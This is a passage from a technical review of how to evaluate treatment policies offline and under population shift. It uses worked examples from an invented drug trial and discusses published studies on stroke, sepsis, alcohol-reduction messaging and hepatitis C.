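The threshold is an estimate with a standard error of 0.102, and Spini advises using its lower confidence limit. A one-sided 95% limit is about 0.16, which again leaves only those three states, even if smoking adds nothing. The effect on prescriptions was much more fragile, with a threshold of 0.054. That is less than the divergence of 0.127 between the lottery's participants and similar people in Oregon itself.

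### Whether worst cases are too pessimistic

A worst-case rule can reject a good policy. An agency that insisted on a = 0.2 would keep every hospital on the standard drug, because the new drug's worst-case gain is −0.20. A hospital with 30% older patients would miss out on a gain of 0.08 to protect against a population it will never have. Singh and colleagues (2022) make this objection to methods that let everything shift, and support it by comparing ten American states, two periods of business loans and eleven hospitals. In most pairs, only some of the variables had shifted. For example, 4 of 28 variables had shifted between the loans made before and after 2006.

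The researchers propose allowing shifts only in variables that an expert thinks could plausibly change, but this does not always make the worst-case estimate much less pessimistic. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, where death scores −1 and discharge +1, a policy's ordinary estimated value was −0.04. The worst case was −0.94 when all the variables could shift and −0.66 when only the patients' glucose levels could. The simulation involved sequences of decisions. The researchers did not check either worst-case estimate against the policy's value in a changed population, so the comparison shows only that the second is less pessimistic. If the expert leaves out frailty and the next hospital has many more frail patients, the estimate is no longer a worst case.

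Jeong and Namkoong accept that their measure may be too conservative when only a few variables are likely to shift, and say that an analyst can restrict it to those variables. They defend its caution when a decision has to benefit every group. The worst-case gain is also less pessimistic than the worst-case value. At a = 0.5 the new drug's value falls by 0.10, but the standard drug's value also falls, so the gain falls by only 0.08.

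*Multi-CATE* (2024) instead audits a model of treatment effects for bias that remains under different patient mixes, and corrects the model. It aims to bring the average predicted effect close to the truth in a population that nobody specified beforehand. This approach is less pessimistic than a worst-case estimate, but the agency can't use it today to determine whether the policy would be safe everywhere.

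The worst case can also show how to improve a policy. In the invented trial, the worst-off patients are the older ones. A policy that keeps them on the standard drug has a gain of 0.20 for younger patients and zero for older ones. Its worst-case gain is 0.12 at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 0.2, so no mix of the trial's two age groups would make it worse than giving everyone the standard drug.

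## When the same treatment works differently at the new site

The estimate of 0.50 for the second hospital assumes that the new drug works as well there, at any given age, as it did in the trial. If it succeeds in 20% of the hospital's older patients rather than 30%, its value there is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.44. This change in P(y | z, t) is an outcome shift, which machine-learning researchers often call concept drift. A density ratio for age cannot correct for it.

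### Why contexts cannot reveal the change

Outcomes at a given age can change because the care around the drug differs. Trial staff may phone patients to check that they are taking it, while a busy hospital does not. Outcomes can also change because the two populations differ in something the trial did not record, such as frailty. Suppose the new drug worked for 40% of frail younger patients in the trial and 90% of other younger patients. If half of the hospital's younger patients are frail, instead of one in five as in the trial, the drug works for 65% of the younger group instead of 80%. The value is then 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.30, which is again 0.44.

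In all these cases the hospital would send the analyst the same contexts, so the density ratios, the estimate of 0.50 and its standard error would not change. Detecting the difference would require outcomes from many patients on the new drug. Even if the analyst knew the trial's 30% exactly, the hospital would have to treat about 150 older patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%.

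An outcome shift can also change which personalised policy is best. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, point out that a new patient mix alone cannot do this if the policy can use the whole context. In the invented trial, giving the new drug to younger patients and the standard drug to older ones is best for any mix of ages. But if the new drug worked for only 55% of younger patients at the hospital, the standard drug, at 60%, would be better for both age groups.

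### One limit on every kind of change

The worst case over subpopulations does not cover an outcome shift, because it keeps outcomes at each context fixed. The same is true of the RISe method of Singh and colleagues when the expert marks only patient characteristics as variable. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, instead put a single limit on the joint distribution of contexts and outcomes. Their uncertainty set, often called a ball, contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trial's is at most r. The lowest value of the policy in that set is

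max over τ of { −τ × ln E[exp(−Y / τ)] − τ × r },

where the average is over the trial's population with everyone treated under the target policy. The analyst again has to search over only one number, τ. The worst-case distribution gives each patient a weight proportional to exp(−Y / τ), so patients with poor outcomes become more common.

The records come from the logging rule, so the analyst replaces the average with Σ wᵢ exp(−Yᵢ / τ) / Σ wᵢ, where the wᵢ are the usual importance weights. The weight has to stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues note that a rival estimator that puts it inside does not converge to the right answer, however much data there are.

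For this method to cover the second hospital, r has to be at least 0.40. The change in ages has a divergence of 0.38 from the trial, and the fall from 30% to 20% among older patients adds 0.6 × 0.026, or about 0.02. With r at 0.40, the formula gives the new drug a worst-case value of 0.27, with a standard error of 0.026. The true value at the hospital is 0.44.

The gap arises because the analyst needed most of the allowance for age, but the method can use all of it on outcomes. The worst case at r = 0.40 is a hospital where only 36% of patients are older, but the drug works for 38% of younger patients and 6% of older ones.

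Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose r. If data exist from several places, the analyst can measure how much those places differ. They did this with turnout in different cities in Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate the worst case for a range of limits and pick the largest r for which the value lost if nothing changes is acceptable. They compare this loss to an insurance premium.

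### Separate limits for patients and outcomes

A single limit is pessimistic, and when the outcome is success or failure it has the more serious problem that it can't change which policy ranks higher. With such outcomes, the average of exp(−Y / τ) depends only on the policy's overall success rate, so a policy that does better in the trial's own patient mix also has the better worst case. The new drug would therefore beat the standard drug at every r, even if an older population would do better on the standard drug.

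In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues observed this failure in experiments on learning policies. (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the best worst case.) They also note that the Michigan voting test avoided the problem only because the team had added a different constant to the outcome for each treatment, so the outcome was no longer a yes-or-no variable.

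Their remedy is to set one limit, r_Y, for outcomes and another, r_Z, for the patient mix. The calculation has two steps. For each context and treatment, the analyst finds the worst average outcome:

q(z, t) = max over τ of { −τ × ln E[exp(−Y / τ) | z, t] − τ × r_Y }.

The analyst then averages q(z, t) over the policy's treatments in each context and applies the same formula to the patient mix:

V = max over η of { −η × ln E[exp(−Σₜ π(t | Z) q(Z, t) / η)] − η × r_Z }.

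For the second hospital, r_Z is 0.38 and r_Y is 0.026. The worst-case success rates on the new drug are then 70% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and the worst-case mix has 60% older patients. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the standard drug works as well at the hospital as in the trial.

| | New drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the trial's patient mix | 0.70 | 0.58 |
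| Worst case with one limit of 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Worst case with separate limits of 0.38 and 0.026 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| True value at the second hospital | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Separate limits bring the worst case for the new drug much closer to the truth, and they correctly put the standard drug ahead. Mu and colleagues mention that the outcome limit could also differ between treatments, although the analyst would then have to choose more numbers. Different limits would suit the second hospital, which knows from its own records how well the standard drug works. With an outcome limit of zero for that drug, its worst-case value would be 0.54.

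The method needs enough records of every treatment in every context, because it estimates each q(z, t) separately. For contexts with many variables, Mu and colleagues fit a model instead, which does not have the same guarantee. The analyst also has to supply r_Y, because trial data cannot show how far outcomes will move at a site where nobody has used the drug.

### Measuring change by distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on how similar two patients are. It is infinite if the new site has even one kind of patient the trial lacked, such as 60-year-olds in place of 55-year-olds. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* shows another drawback with an example in which two populations both have a divergence of 0.21 from the original, even though one of them has fewer high-risk patients than the original and is easier to treat.

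The paper keeps the separate limits but measures change by the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a patient or an outcome further takes more effort. The paper uses outcomes where lower is better, so its worst case is a maximum.

Luong and colleagues let the analyst choose how to measure effort, because changes in a patient's condition that are numerically equal can differ greatly in clinical importance. If moving a patient from one age group to the other counts as 1 unit of effort, the second hospital is at a distance of 0.4 from the trial, since 40% of patients have to change group. If turning a success into a failure also counts as 1 unit, an outcome limit of 0.1 allows every success rate to fall by up to 10 percentage points. The worst case for the new drug is then 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.40, as before.

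#### A lower bound that allows for chance

The figure of 0.40 uses the exact success rates. With real data the analyst knows only estimates, so Luong and colleagues subtract a margin from each worst-case success rate before looking for the worst patient mix. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(1.57 / N) + √(ln(2k / δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of patients with that context and treatment, k is the number of combinations of context and treatment, and δ is the accepted chance of error. A rate that would fall below zero becomes zero, as does the rate for any combination with no patients. A smaller margin, for uncertainty about the patient mix, comes off at the end. The result is below the true worst-case value with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for all policies at once, so a team can search for the best policy without a further correction for having searched.

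The guarantee makes the lower bound very cautious. For the 50 older patients on the new drug, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.40, which lowers the bound on their success rate to zero. For the 400 younger ones it is 0.14. The lower bound for the policy at the second hospital is therefore 0.17, compared with the exact worst case of 0.40. In 1.16 million simulated data sets, the true robust value never fell outside the margin, and the margin was always at least 2.79 times the error that 95% of estimates stayed within. The guarantee is sound, but a smaller margin would have been enough for the distributions tested.

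#### What the trial has to cover

When a team uses this bound to learn a policy, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to C / √n. C measures how well the trial covers the best policy's choices:

C = max over Q in the set of Σ_z [Q(z) / √P(z)] × Σₜ π*(t | z) / √μ(t | z).

Here π* is the policy with the best worst-case performance. The inner sum includes only treatments that π* uses, so the trial need not have tested the others thoroughly, whereas the methods of Mu and colleagues and of the Wasserstein paper require enough data on every treatment. Every context still has to appear in the trial, because the uncertainty set allows any context to become more common.

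In the invented trial, π* gives the new drug to younger patients and the standard drug to older ones. C is 1.78 for the trial's own age mix and 2.18 if the share of older patients can rise to 60%. Allowing for that change therefore takes about 50% more patients for the same guarantee. Luong and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

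### Stroke patients in four countries left out of the data

Luong and colleagues tested their learner on the International Stroke Trial, which randomised 19,435 patients with suspected stroke to six combinations of aspirin and heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The outcome was being alive and independent after six months. The context combined age (under 70, or 70 and over) with whether the patient was fully conscious, giving four levels. The new sites were Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands, with 2,002 patients, and the learner used data only from the 17,283 patients in the other countries.

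To set the limit on the patient mix, they measured how far each training country was from the average and took a distance that 90% of countries fell within. They then tried multiples of this distance, combined with several outcome limits, on groups of training countries held out in turn. The best combination was twice the measured distance with an outcome limit of 5 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated rate of good outcomes in the four countries | Learner's advantage (90% interval) |
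|---|---|---|
| Learner with both limits | 43.4% | |
| Same learner, limits set to zero | 36.3% | 7.1 points (1.2 to 11.5) |
| Single limit on the joint distribution | 35.8% | 7.5 points (2.3 to 11.1) |
| Importance weighting, no limits | 35.1% | 8.3 points (2.5 to 14.9) |

These figures weight the four countries equally, and Austria, with 229 patients in eight hospitals, accounts for almost two-thirds of the 7.1-point advantage over the same learner without limits. That advantage was 17.9 points in Austria, 5.5 in Australia, 2.9 in Czechia and 1.9 in the Netherlands. In Australia, plain importance weighting did better than the learner with or without limits. On the countries used for tuning, the limits had added less than one point, and most combinations had produced a policy with exactly the same estimated value as no limits. A second estimator, which used only importance weights, also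 ranked the learner with limits first, but its interval for the advantage over importance weighting ran from −3.1 to 18.4.

So the true effect of the limits is probably smaller than seven points. The test shows that limits based on the differences among past sites can produce a policy that still performs well at new ones, but not whether the lower bound would have been a useful forecast. Luong and colleagues compared the policies' estimated values but did not check the bound against them.

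In the same test, the learned policy could give heparin to at most 30% of patients on average, but that average weighted the four contexts equally. With each country's actual mix of contexts, the policy would have given heparin to between 28% and 49% of patients.

### A limit on the odds of entering the trial

Some analysts assume that patients who match on every relevant characteristic, recorded or not, have the same outcomes at every site. They then limit how much the unrecorded characteristics, such as frailty, can differ between the trial and the new site, rather than limiting the outcomes directly.

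Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, start from the model used to compute the density ratio. This model predicts the odds that a patient comes from the new population rather than the trial. They assume that the true odds, which also depend on unrecorded characteristics, differ from the predicted odds by at most a factor of G in either direction. If G = 1, the model is exact, and if G = 2, the true odds can be anywhere from half to twice the predicted odds. G covers every source of error in the odds, including a badly fitted model.

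The new drug's estimated value of 0.50 at the second hospital means that half of the reweighted outcomes are successes. If G is 1.5, the weight on each success could be too high by a factor of 1.5, and the true share of successes could be as low as 0.50 / 1.5 = 0.33. The failures would then need 1.33 times their weight to keep the average weight at 1, which is within the limit of 1.5. If the weights on the failures are too high instead, the share of successes could be as high as 0.67. For G = 2, the range is 0.25 to 0.75, which includes both a very good drug and a poor one.

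#### Limit curves

Ek and Zachariah's method bounds individual outcomes, so a clinic can see how bad things might be for its next patient. They score outcomes as losses. A limit curve gives, for each probability α, a loss that the next patient at the new site will exceed with probability at most α. The construction has four steps:

1. Multiply each trial patient's modelled odds by the importance weight, then divide by G for a low weight and multiply by G for a high one.
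2. Split the trial's patients at random into two parts. Use the first part to find a value that the next patient's high weight will exceed with probability at most β.
3. In the second part, for a candidate limit, add up the low weights of patients whose loss is within the limit. Divide by the sum of those low weights, the high weights of the other patients, and the value from step 2.
4. Take the smallest limit for which this fraction is at least (1 − α) / (1 − β), and repeat for different values of β to find the tightest limit.

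Giving low weights to good outcomes and high weights to bad ones makes the fraction pessimistic. The guarantee holds at any sample size if G is large enough and the patients are independent. If a few patients have enormous odds, the curve remains valid but is of little use to the clinic, because the limit for small α becomes the largest possible loss.

The fraction in step 3 does not hold the average weight at 1, so it gives somewhat more cautious results than the ranges above. In a very large trial with the invented success rates, the guaranteed success rate would be 0.31 at G = 1.5 and 0.20 at G = 2. A limit curve is more useful for a measured quantity, such as a blood level, than for success or failure, where the only possible limits are 0 and 1.

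#### Choosing G by leaving out recorded factors

Nobody can measure the influence of an unrecorded characteristic, so Ek and Zachariah adapt a method from Huang. They leave out one recorded characteristic at a time, refit the model of trial entry, and see by what factor the odds of entry change. If the odds change by less than a factor of 2 for nearly all patients, whichever characteristic is left out, then G = 2 is enough for an unrecorded characteristic no more influential than the recorded ones.

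In the invented example, the odds that a patient comes from the hospital are 1.5 for older patients and 0.25 for younger ones. If the model leaves out age, the odds are 0.5 for everyone. Leaving out age therefore changes the odds by a factor of 3 for older patients and 2 for younger ones. If some unrecorded characteristic mattered as much as age, G would have to be 3, and the drug's value could range from 0.17 to 0.83. The hypothetical change in frailty, from 20% to 50% of younger patients, requires a G of 2.5.

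The benchmark relies on the judgement that the unrecorded characteristic matters less than the recorded one it is compared with. But a patient's reasons for volunteering for a trial, or a doctor's reasons for referring them, could easily matter more than age or income.

#### The tests

The first test used simulated patients with two recorded characteristics and one hidden one, which affected the outcome of treatment. It used 1,000 trial patients, half to fit the model of trial entry and half to compute the limit curves, and 2,000 contexts from the new population. In one of the new populations, logistic regression fit trial entry poorly, while a more flexible model made of many decision trees came close to the true odds. Even with the flexible model, ordinary reweighting and the limit curve with G = 1 both gave invalid limits, which patients exceeded more often than the stated rate. Leaving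 out one recorded characteristic suggested G = 2, and as G rose to 2 the limits became valid and then conservative.

The second test used an American health survey from 2013 and 2014 to study how eating fish affects mercury in the blood. Ek and Zachariah divided 1,107 people into 461 "trial" participants and 646 members of a new population, according to sex, age, income and smoking history, then hid the smoking history from the analysis. Leaving out age, income or education changed the odds by less than a factor of 2, which suggested a G between 1.5 and 2. They could guarantee with 90% probability that someone in the new population who ate less than one serving of fish a month would have blood mercury below 8 micrograms per litre, a guidance limit for women of childbearing age.

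This is an illustration more than a test, because the researchers simulated the random assignment and generated the mercury levels from a fitted model. They also built the difference between the groups partly from age and income, which made a hidden factor of similar strength likely. In a real trial, a hidden factor might not be of similar strength.

### Tighter bounds from matching recorded characteristics

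The range from 0.33 to 0.67 does not take into account the hospital's known mix of patients. If 60% of them are older, the corrected weights must still give 60% older patients, whatever unrecorded differences exist. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) add this requirement in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*. They let each patient's weight vary by a factor of up to G, and search for the lowest and highest treatment effects among the sets of weights that reproduce the new site's averages in the treated and untreated groups separately. The search is a linear programme, which software can solve quickly.

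| G | Value of the new drug, average weight held at 1 | Value when the weights also match the hospital's ages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.22 to 0.83 |

Matching helps because the weights can then lower the drug's estimated success rate only by making successes rarer within each age group, not by adding older patients. At G = 1.5, the lowest possible success rate for older patients is 20%, so this limit is just large enough to cover the hypothetical fall from 30%.

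Bounds on the gain over the standard drug are wider, because both drugs' success rates can change. At G = 1.5 with ages matched, the gain at the hospital lies between −0.29 and 0.26. Even at a site with the same ages as the trial, where the estimated gain is 0.12, the lower bound reaches zero at a G of about 1.2. A modest unrecorded difference could therefore cancel the gain, even before allowing for chance.

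Nie and colleagues tested their method on California's GAIN programme, which moved people from welfare into work and ran randomised trials in several counties. They used the Los Angeles trial to bound the effect on income in Riverside, then did the reverse, and compared each set of bounds with the effect found in that county's own trial. Matching made the bounds considerably narrower, and as G grew they came to include that effect. In one simulation, the interval began to cover the true effect just as G reached its true value, so it was no wider than necessary.

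Unlike Ek and Zachariah, they use a separate factor, M, for errors in the model of recorded characteristics, and multiply it by G. If M and G are both 1.2, the combined limit is 1.44. They recommend reporting the bounds for a wide range of G and asking experts which values are realistic.

### Recovering the new site's outcomes from several studies

Bounds are the best an analyst can do without further information about how outcomes arise. With such information, it is sometimes possible to calculate the new outcomes. Liao and colleagues split P(y | z, t) into parts that can come from different studies. One of their cases involves a mediator, which is something the treatment affects and which in turn affects the outcome. If W is the mediator, then

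P(y | z, t) = Σ_w P(w | z, t) × P(y | z, t, w).

Suppose that the new drug works for 40% of older patients who finish the course and for none who stop early. In the trial, 75% finished, which gives the success rate of 30%. At a hospital that does not phone its patients, only 50% might finish. If a small study at a site with similar follow-up measures that 50%, the analyst can multiply it by the trial's 40% to get a success rate of 20%. The small study only needs to count who finished, which is quicker than recording whether the drug worked.

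In another case, the treatment does not affect the characteristic, as with frailty. The success rates of 40% and 90% would come from a trial that recorded frailty, and the share of frail patients would come from a survey at the hospital. If half of the younger patients are frail, their overall success rate is 65%, as before.

Much of the paper deals with data in which unrecorded causes influenced the choice of treatment. It corrects for them with additional variables, such as one that affects the outcome only through the treatment. A randomised trial does not need this correction for the treatment itself, but it does not randomise which patients finish the course. If the trial lost touch mainly with its sickest patients, while the hospital loses touch with those who live far away, the success rate among patients who finish will differ between the two places, and the combined figure of 20%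 will be wrong.

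## Use on patient data and the steps before deployment

Every method described so far starts from a usable estimate for the patients in the data. With real patients, an analyst's ability to get that estimate depends largely on whether the treatment probabilities are known.

### Trials with known probabilities

The Drink Less trial, which sent evening messages at random to people who wanted to cut down on alcohol, is close to an ideal case for off-policy evaluation. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) reports that 349 participants each had 30 evenings in the trial, for a total of 10,470 decisions, and that all of them were available for a message every evening.

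Kim and Jang used these data to estimate how many times in 30 days a person would open the app within an hour of the 8 PM decision, under policies that send different numbers of messages. The estimate rose with the number of messages, from about 1.2 openings to about 3.7. The effective sample size ranged from about 4,650 to the full 10,470 decisions, and no weight was above 2.375. The smallest sample size and the limit on the weights are consistent with a policy that sends nothing on 95% of evenings, which would have a weight of 0.95/0.4 = 2.375 on those evenings and an effective sample size of about 4,630.

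The best policy that used the person's current state gained another 0.22 openings over a policy that sent messages equally often but ignored that state, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across resampled data. Kim and Jang also looked for the best policy under a limit of 15 messages per person. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate among those that met the limit on average gave 2.66 openings and a 15% chance of exceeding the limit, but that chance varied by 8 percentage points between resamples. Their own rule, which admits only policies whose estimated chance of exceeding the limit is at most 20%, gave 2.63 openings and a chance of 11.5%, which varied by only 1 point.

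To check for selection bias, the researchers chose the policy on half of the participants and estimated its value on the other half, repeating this 50 times. The new estimates were no lower than the original ones. But both halves came from the same trial, so the check doesn't show how the policy would perform in other people. The small weights also show that each evening was weighted separately, so if people tire of messages over several weeks, the estimates may be too high for the policies that send messages most often.

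*PFN-TS* (2026) replayed the same trial to compare algorithms that keep learning as data arrive. It treated the 10,470 evenings as one sequence and estimated each algorithm's value with self-normalised weights, using the doubly robust estimator as a check. The paper's own algorithm had the highest estimate by the end, but another did better over shorter runs. The paper advises against using its algorithm for high-stakes decisions without validation in the particular application.

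HeartSteps sent walking suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.6 whenever the participant was available, which excluded times when they were driving or already walking. Liao and colleagues analysed 37 of the 44 adults in the first study. They compared three policies by the long-run average of the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour:

| Policy | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
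| Send whenever the person is available | 3.127 | 2.840 to 3.413 |
| Send only at home or at work | 3.155 | 2.893 to 3.417 |
| Never send | 2.962 | Not reported |

The home-or-work policy beat sending nothing by about 0.19, or roughly 55 steps on an average of 248. The 95% interval for this gain is −0.016 to 0.402, equivalent to between a 2% loss and a 49% gain in steps. With a margin of zero, the policy narrowly fails the pass rule. The data also cannot show whether location matters, since the interval for the difference between the first two policies runs from −0.161 to 0.217.

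Liao and colleagues do not give an effective sample size for this analysis. For a single decision, it would be 60% of the records for a policy that always sends suggestions and 40% for one that never does. A long-run average also depends on how a policy changes the participant's later state, and they model this effect. They left out four people who dropped out early, which could matter for an app meant to run for a year, because people who find the suggestions a burden may be the ones who quit.

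In *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, Varatharajah and Berry (2022) replayed the International Stroke Trial, which Luong and colleagues also used for their test on held-out countries. They went through the patients in order and let an algorithm choose aspirin, heparin, both or neither for each one. The algorithm learned separately for patients with and without atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Success meant leaving hospital alive within two weeks. They calculated each treatment's success rate in each group and drew simulated outcomes at those rates.

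Varatharajah and Berry report a gain of 72.63% over random assignment, which is a reduction in the number of patients who got something other than the best treatment, not a gain in survival. An even random choice among four treatments misses the best one 75% of the time, and the algorithm missed it about 21% of the time. The "best" treatment was the one with the highest success rate in the same data, so it may have ranked first by chance. The replay gives no interval for any policy's value, and it shows only how quickly the algorithm would find the best treatment if the trial's success rates were exactly right. Varatharajah and Berry call the validity of their simulation model debatable.

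### Routine records

Oselio, Singal and colleagues studied who should get a new class of expensive antiviral drugs when money is short (*Reinforcement learning evaluation of treatment policies for patients with hepatitis C virus*, 2022). They used the records of 3,792 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Because doctors had chosen whom to treat, they used a logistic regression to estimate each patient's probability of starting treatment at each visit. The outcome was a risk score that added up, over a patient's visits, the predicted chance of developing cirrhosis within a year.

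| Policy | Risk score (90% interval) | Patients treated | High-risk patients treated, of 380 | Low-risk patients treated, of 1,882 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps on a blood-test index | 0.028 (0.027 to 0.033) | 2,019 | 307 | 817 |
| Regression on the same index | 0.026 (0.024 to 0.031) | 1,914 | 316 | 672 |
| Regression on all variables | 0.023 (0.022 to 0.029) | 1,637 | 311 | 476 |
| Treatment by predicted risk | 0.016 (0.016 to 0.019) | 1,844 | 346 | 361 |

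The comparison favours treating by predicted risk, which looks clearly best of the four policies. The same model selects patients under this policy and produces the risk scores used to evaluate it, and the team chose the policy's two settings because they gave the lowest score. They also left out 397 patients whose treatment did not clear the virus, which makes treatment look more effective than it was. All four estimates are closer to the lower end of their intervals, which suggests that the bootstrap samples tended to give higher risks than the full data. The published results include no effective sample size and no estimate for the care that patients actually received, so they can be used to rank the four policies but not to show an improvement on current practice.

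*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, by Anton Matsson and colleagues, reports effective sample sizes in a study of 1,565 patients in a rheumatoid arthritis registry and 11,482 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers estimated the doctors' treatment probabilities with decision trees and repeated the whole analysis on 50 random splits of each data set. The outcome for arthritis was 10 minus an index of disease activity, and the outcome for sepsis was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

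| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choices | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment for similar patients | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
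| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

The ranges cover the middle half of the 50 splits, so they are not confidence intervals.

In sepsis, random treatment had the highest estimate of any policy, 97.9. That value means that 99% of patients would survive, compared with 86% under their doctors. The estimate is so high because the effective sample size is 1.6. One or two patients determine the result, and they were usually survivors because 86% of patients survived. The paper calls its figures averages, but 97.9 must be a median. A quarter of the splits gave 59.7 or less and no split can give more than 100, so the average cannot be above 90.

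Matsson and colleagues get more reliable estimates by evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do. They estimate that following the most common treatment for similar patients would improve the arthritis index by 1.8 points on average, with an effective sample size of 406. Choosing among the three most common treatments by past outcomes gave a higher estimate of 3.2, but the effective sample size fell to 17. Unmeasured factors that affect both treatment and outcome could bias either estimate, and the researchers tested the policies only on other patients from the same registry.

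Newer methods have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated sepsis policies on 500 held-out patients. The effective sample size was between 1.0 and 2.1 for every policy except the doctors' own. For one of these policies, a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500. The researchers capped the ratio at each decision at 20, but a patient's weight is the product of the ratios across decisions, and three ratios of 20 multiply to 8,000. They write that their value estimates do not identify treatment effects or changes in mortality.

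A large number of patients does not guarantee a large effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to evaluate learned policies for drugs that prevent clots. The effective sample size was 0.21%, while in the Drink Less trial, with 349 people, it was never below 44%. The researchers therefore used fitted Q evaluation, a direct method for sequences of decisions. The learned policy appeared to improve on the doctors by 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014). Adding an intermediate outcome to the score raised the apparent improvement to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. Despite the low p-value, the paper attributes the improvement to confounding, meaning hidden common causes of treatment and outcome. Estimates read directly from the learned policy's own model were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation.

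### Estimates and later results

There is no known clinical example in which researchers evaluated a policy offline, treated patients under it and compared the two results. Bottou and colleagues made such a comparison in their Bing experiment, but for advertisements.

*Learning to Call* (2025) describes the nearest case in health care, a field trial of phone calls with messages for mothers. An algorithm learned which of seven time slots suited each woman, pooling information across women, and a control group got calls at random times. The team also wanted to evaluate a simpler policy that calls each woman in the slot where she has answered most often. Testing it in the field would have left fewer women in each group, so they estimated its performance from 25,109 calls for which each slot had a known probability of 1/7.

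| Policy | Share of calls answered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler policy | 43.6% | Offline estimate |
| Random times | 44.8% | Field trial |
| Algorithm that pools information | 46.3% | Field trial |

The simpler policy could be slightly better or slightly worse than calling at random times, although the paper describes its shortfall of 1.2 percentage points as statistically significant. Only about 3,600 of the calls fell in the slot that this policy would choose, and each answered one has a weight of 7. If the calls are independent, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the shortfall. Nobody used the simpler policy in the field, so there is no field result to check the estimate against.

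In education, researchers have chosen policies offline and then used them with students. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, studied 1,288 students in a university probability course. They used data from five semesters to choose a ready-made teaching policy for each student in the sixth, based on what was known when the student started. Learning outcomes improved by 208% compared with selection rules written by instructors, and by 136% compared with existing offline selection methods. The medical part of the study used simulated sepsis patients.

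Their method divides people into groups and estimates each policy's gain over the logging rule within each group. They prove that the variance of this estimate is at most

M² × (1/ESS − 1/N),

where M is the largest possible total outcome, N the number of people in the group and ESS the effective sample size. One group had only 45 students. If the effective sample size there were 10, the standard error could be as high as 0.28 × M. The method adds synthetic records to such small groups, but the proof that the estimate is unbiased applies to real records. Mandyam and colleagues found that synthetic records without a correction can give very narrow intervals that miss the true value.

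Simulated deployment is a weaker test. Alves and colleagues ran their policies in a simulator that matched the data the policies had learned from. They describe the result as evidence of internal consistency and of how well the policies could transfer to live use at best.

### The evidence ladder

The gap between estimate and use is the subject of *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review by Yunfan Zhao from September 2026. It arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six steps, and each step depends on those before it. Off-policy evaluation is the core of the third step and contributes to some of the others:

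| Step | Question | What off-policy evaluation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the recorded treatments and outcomes describe the real clinical decision? | Nothing |
| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Effective sample sizes and checks on overlap, but no test for hidden common causes |
| Estimation | Does the policy do better on average? | The estimate and its interval |
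| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Estimates for subgroups, other patient mixes and worst cases |
| Prospective evaluation | Does the policy help when staff use it? | A shortlist of policies to test |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | New estimates, if the clinic keeps randomising some treatments |

#### Before any patient is involved

A team can set up the problem wrongly before the analysis begins. A database may record that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether the patient received it. The chosen outcome can also reward the wrong thing. For example, if shorter hospital stays count as success, a policy can score well by sending patients home too early. Zhao recommends varying the weights given to the parts of the outcome. If small changes lead to very different policies, the team has not yet decided what it wants. The team should rule out in advance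 any treatment that a patient must never get, because an algorithm can still choose it despite a large penalty if the other gains are large enough.

For the identification and estimation steps, Zhao asks for at least two types of estimator, confidence intervals, the effective sample size and the share of decisions that the data cannot support. Agreement between estimators is only a partial check, since they may share a wrong assumption. The random policy for sepsis shows why every estimate should be reported with its effective sample size. Subgroup estimates also need confidence intervals, because a noisy estimate can show no difference between groups even when the policy helps them unequally. *Beyond Prediction* describes further checks on clinical plausibility, such as comparing survival between patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy and those whose doctors did not. It also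 finds that evaluation practice varies widely between studies.

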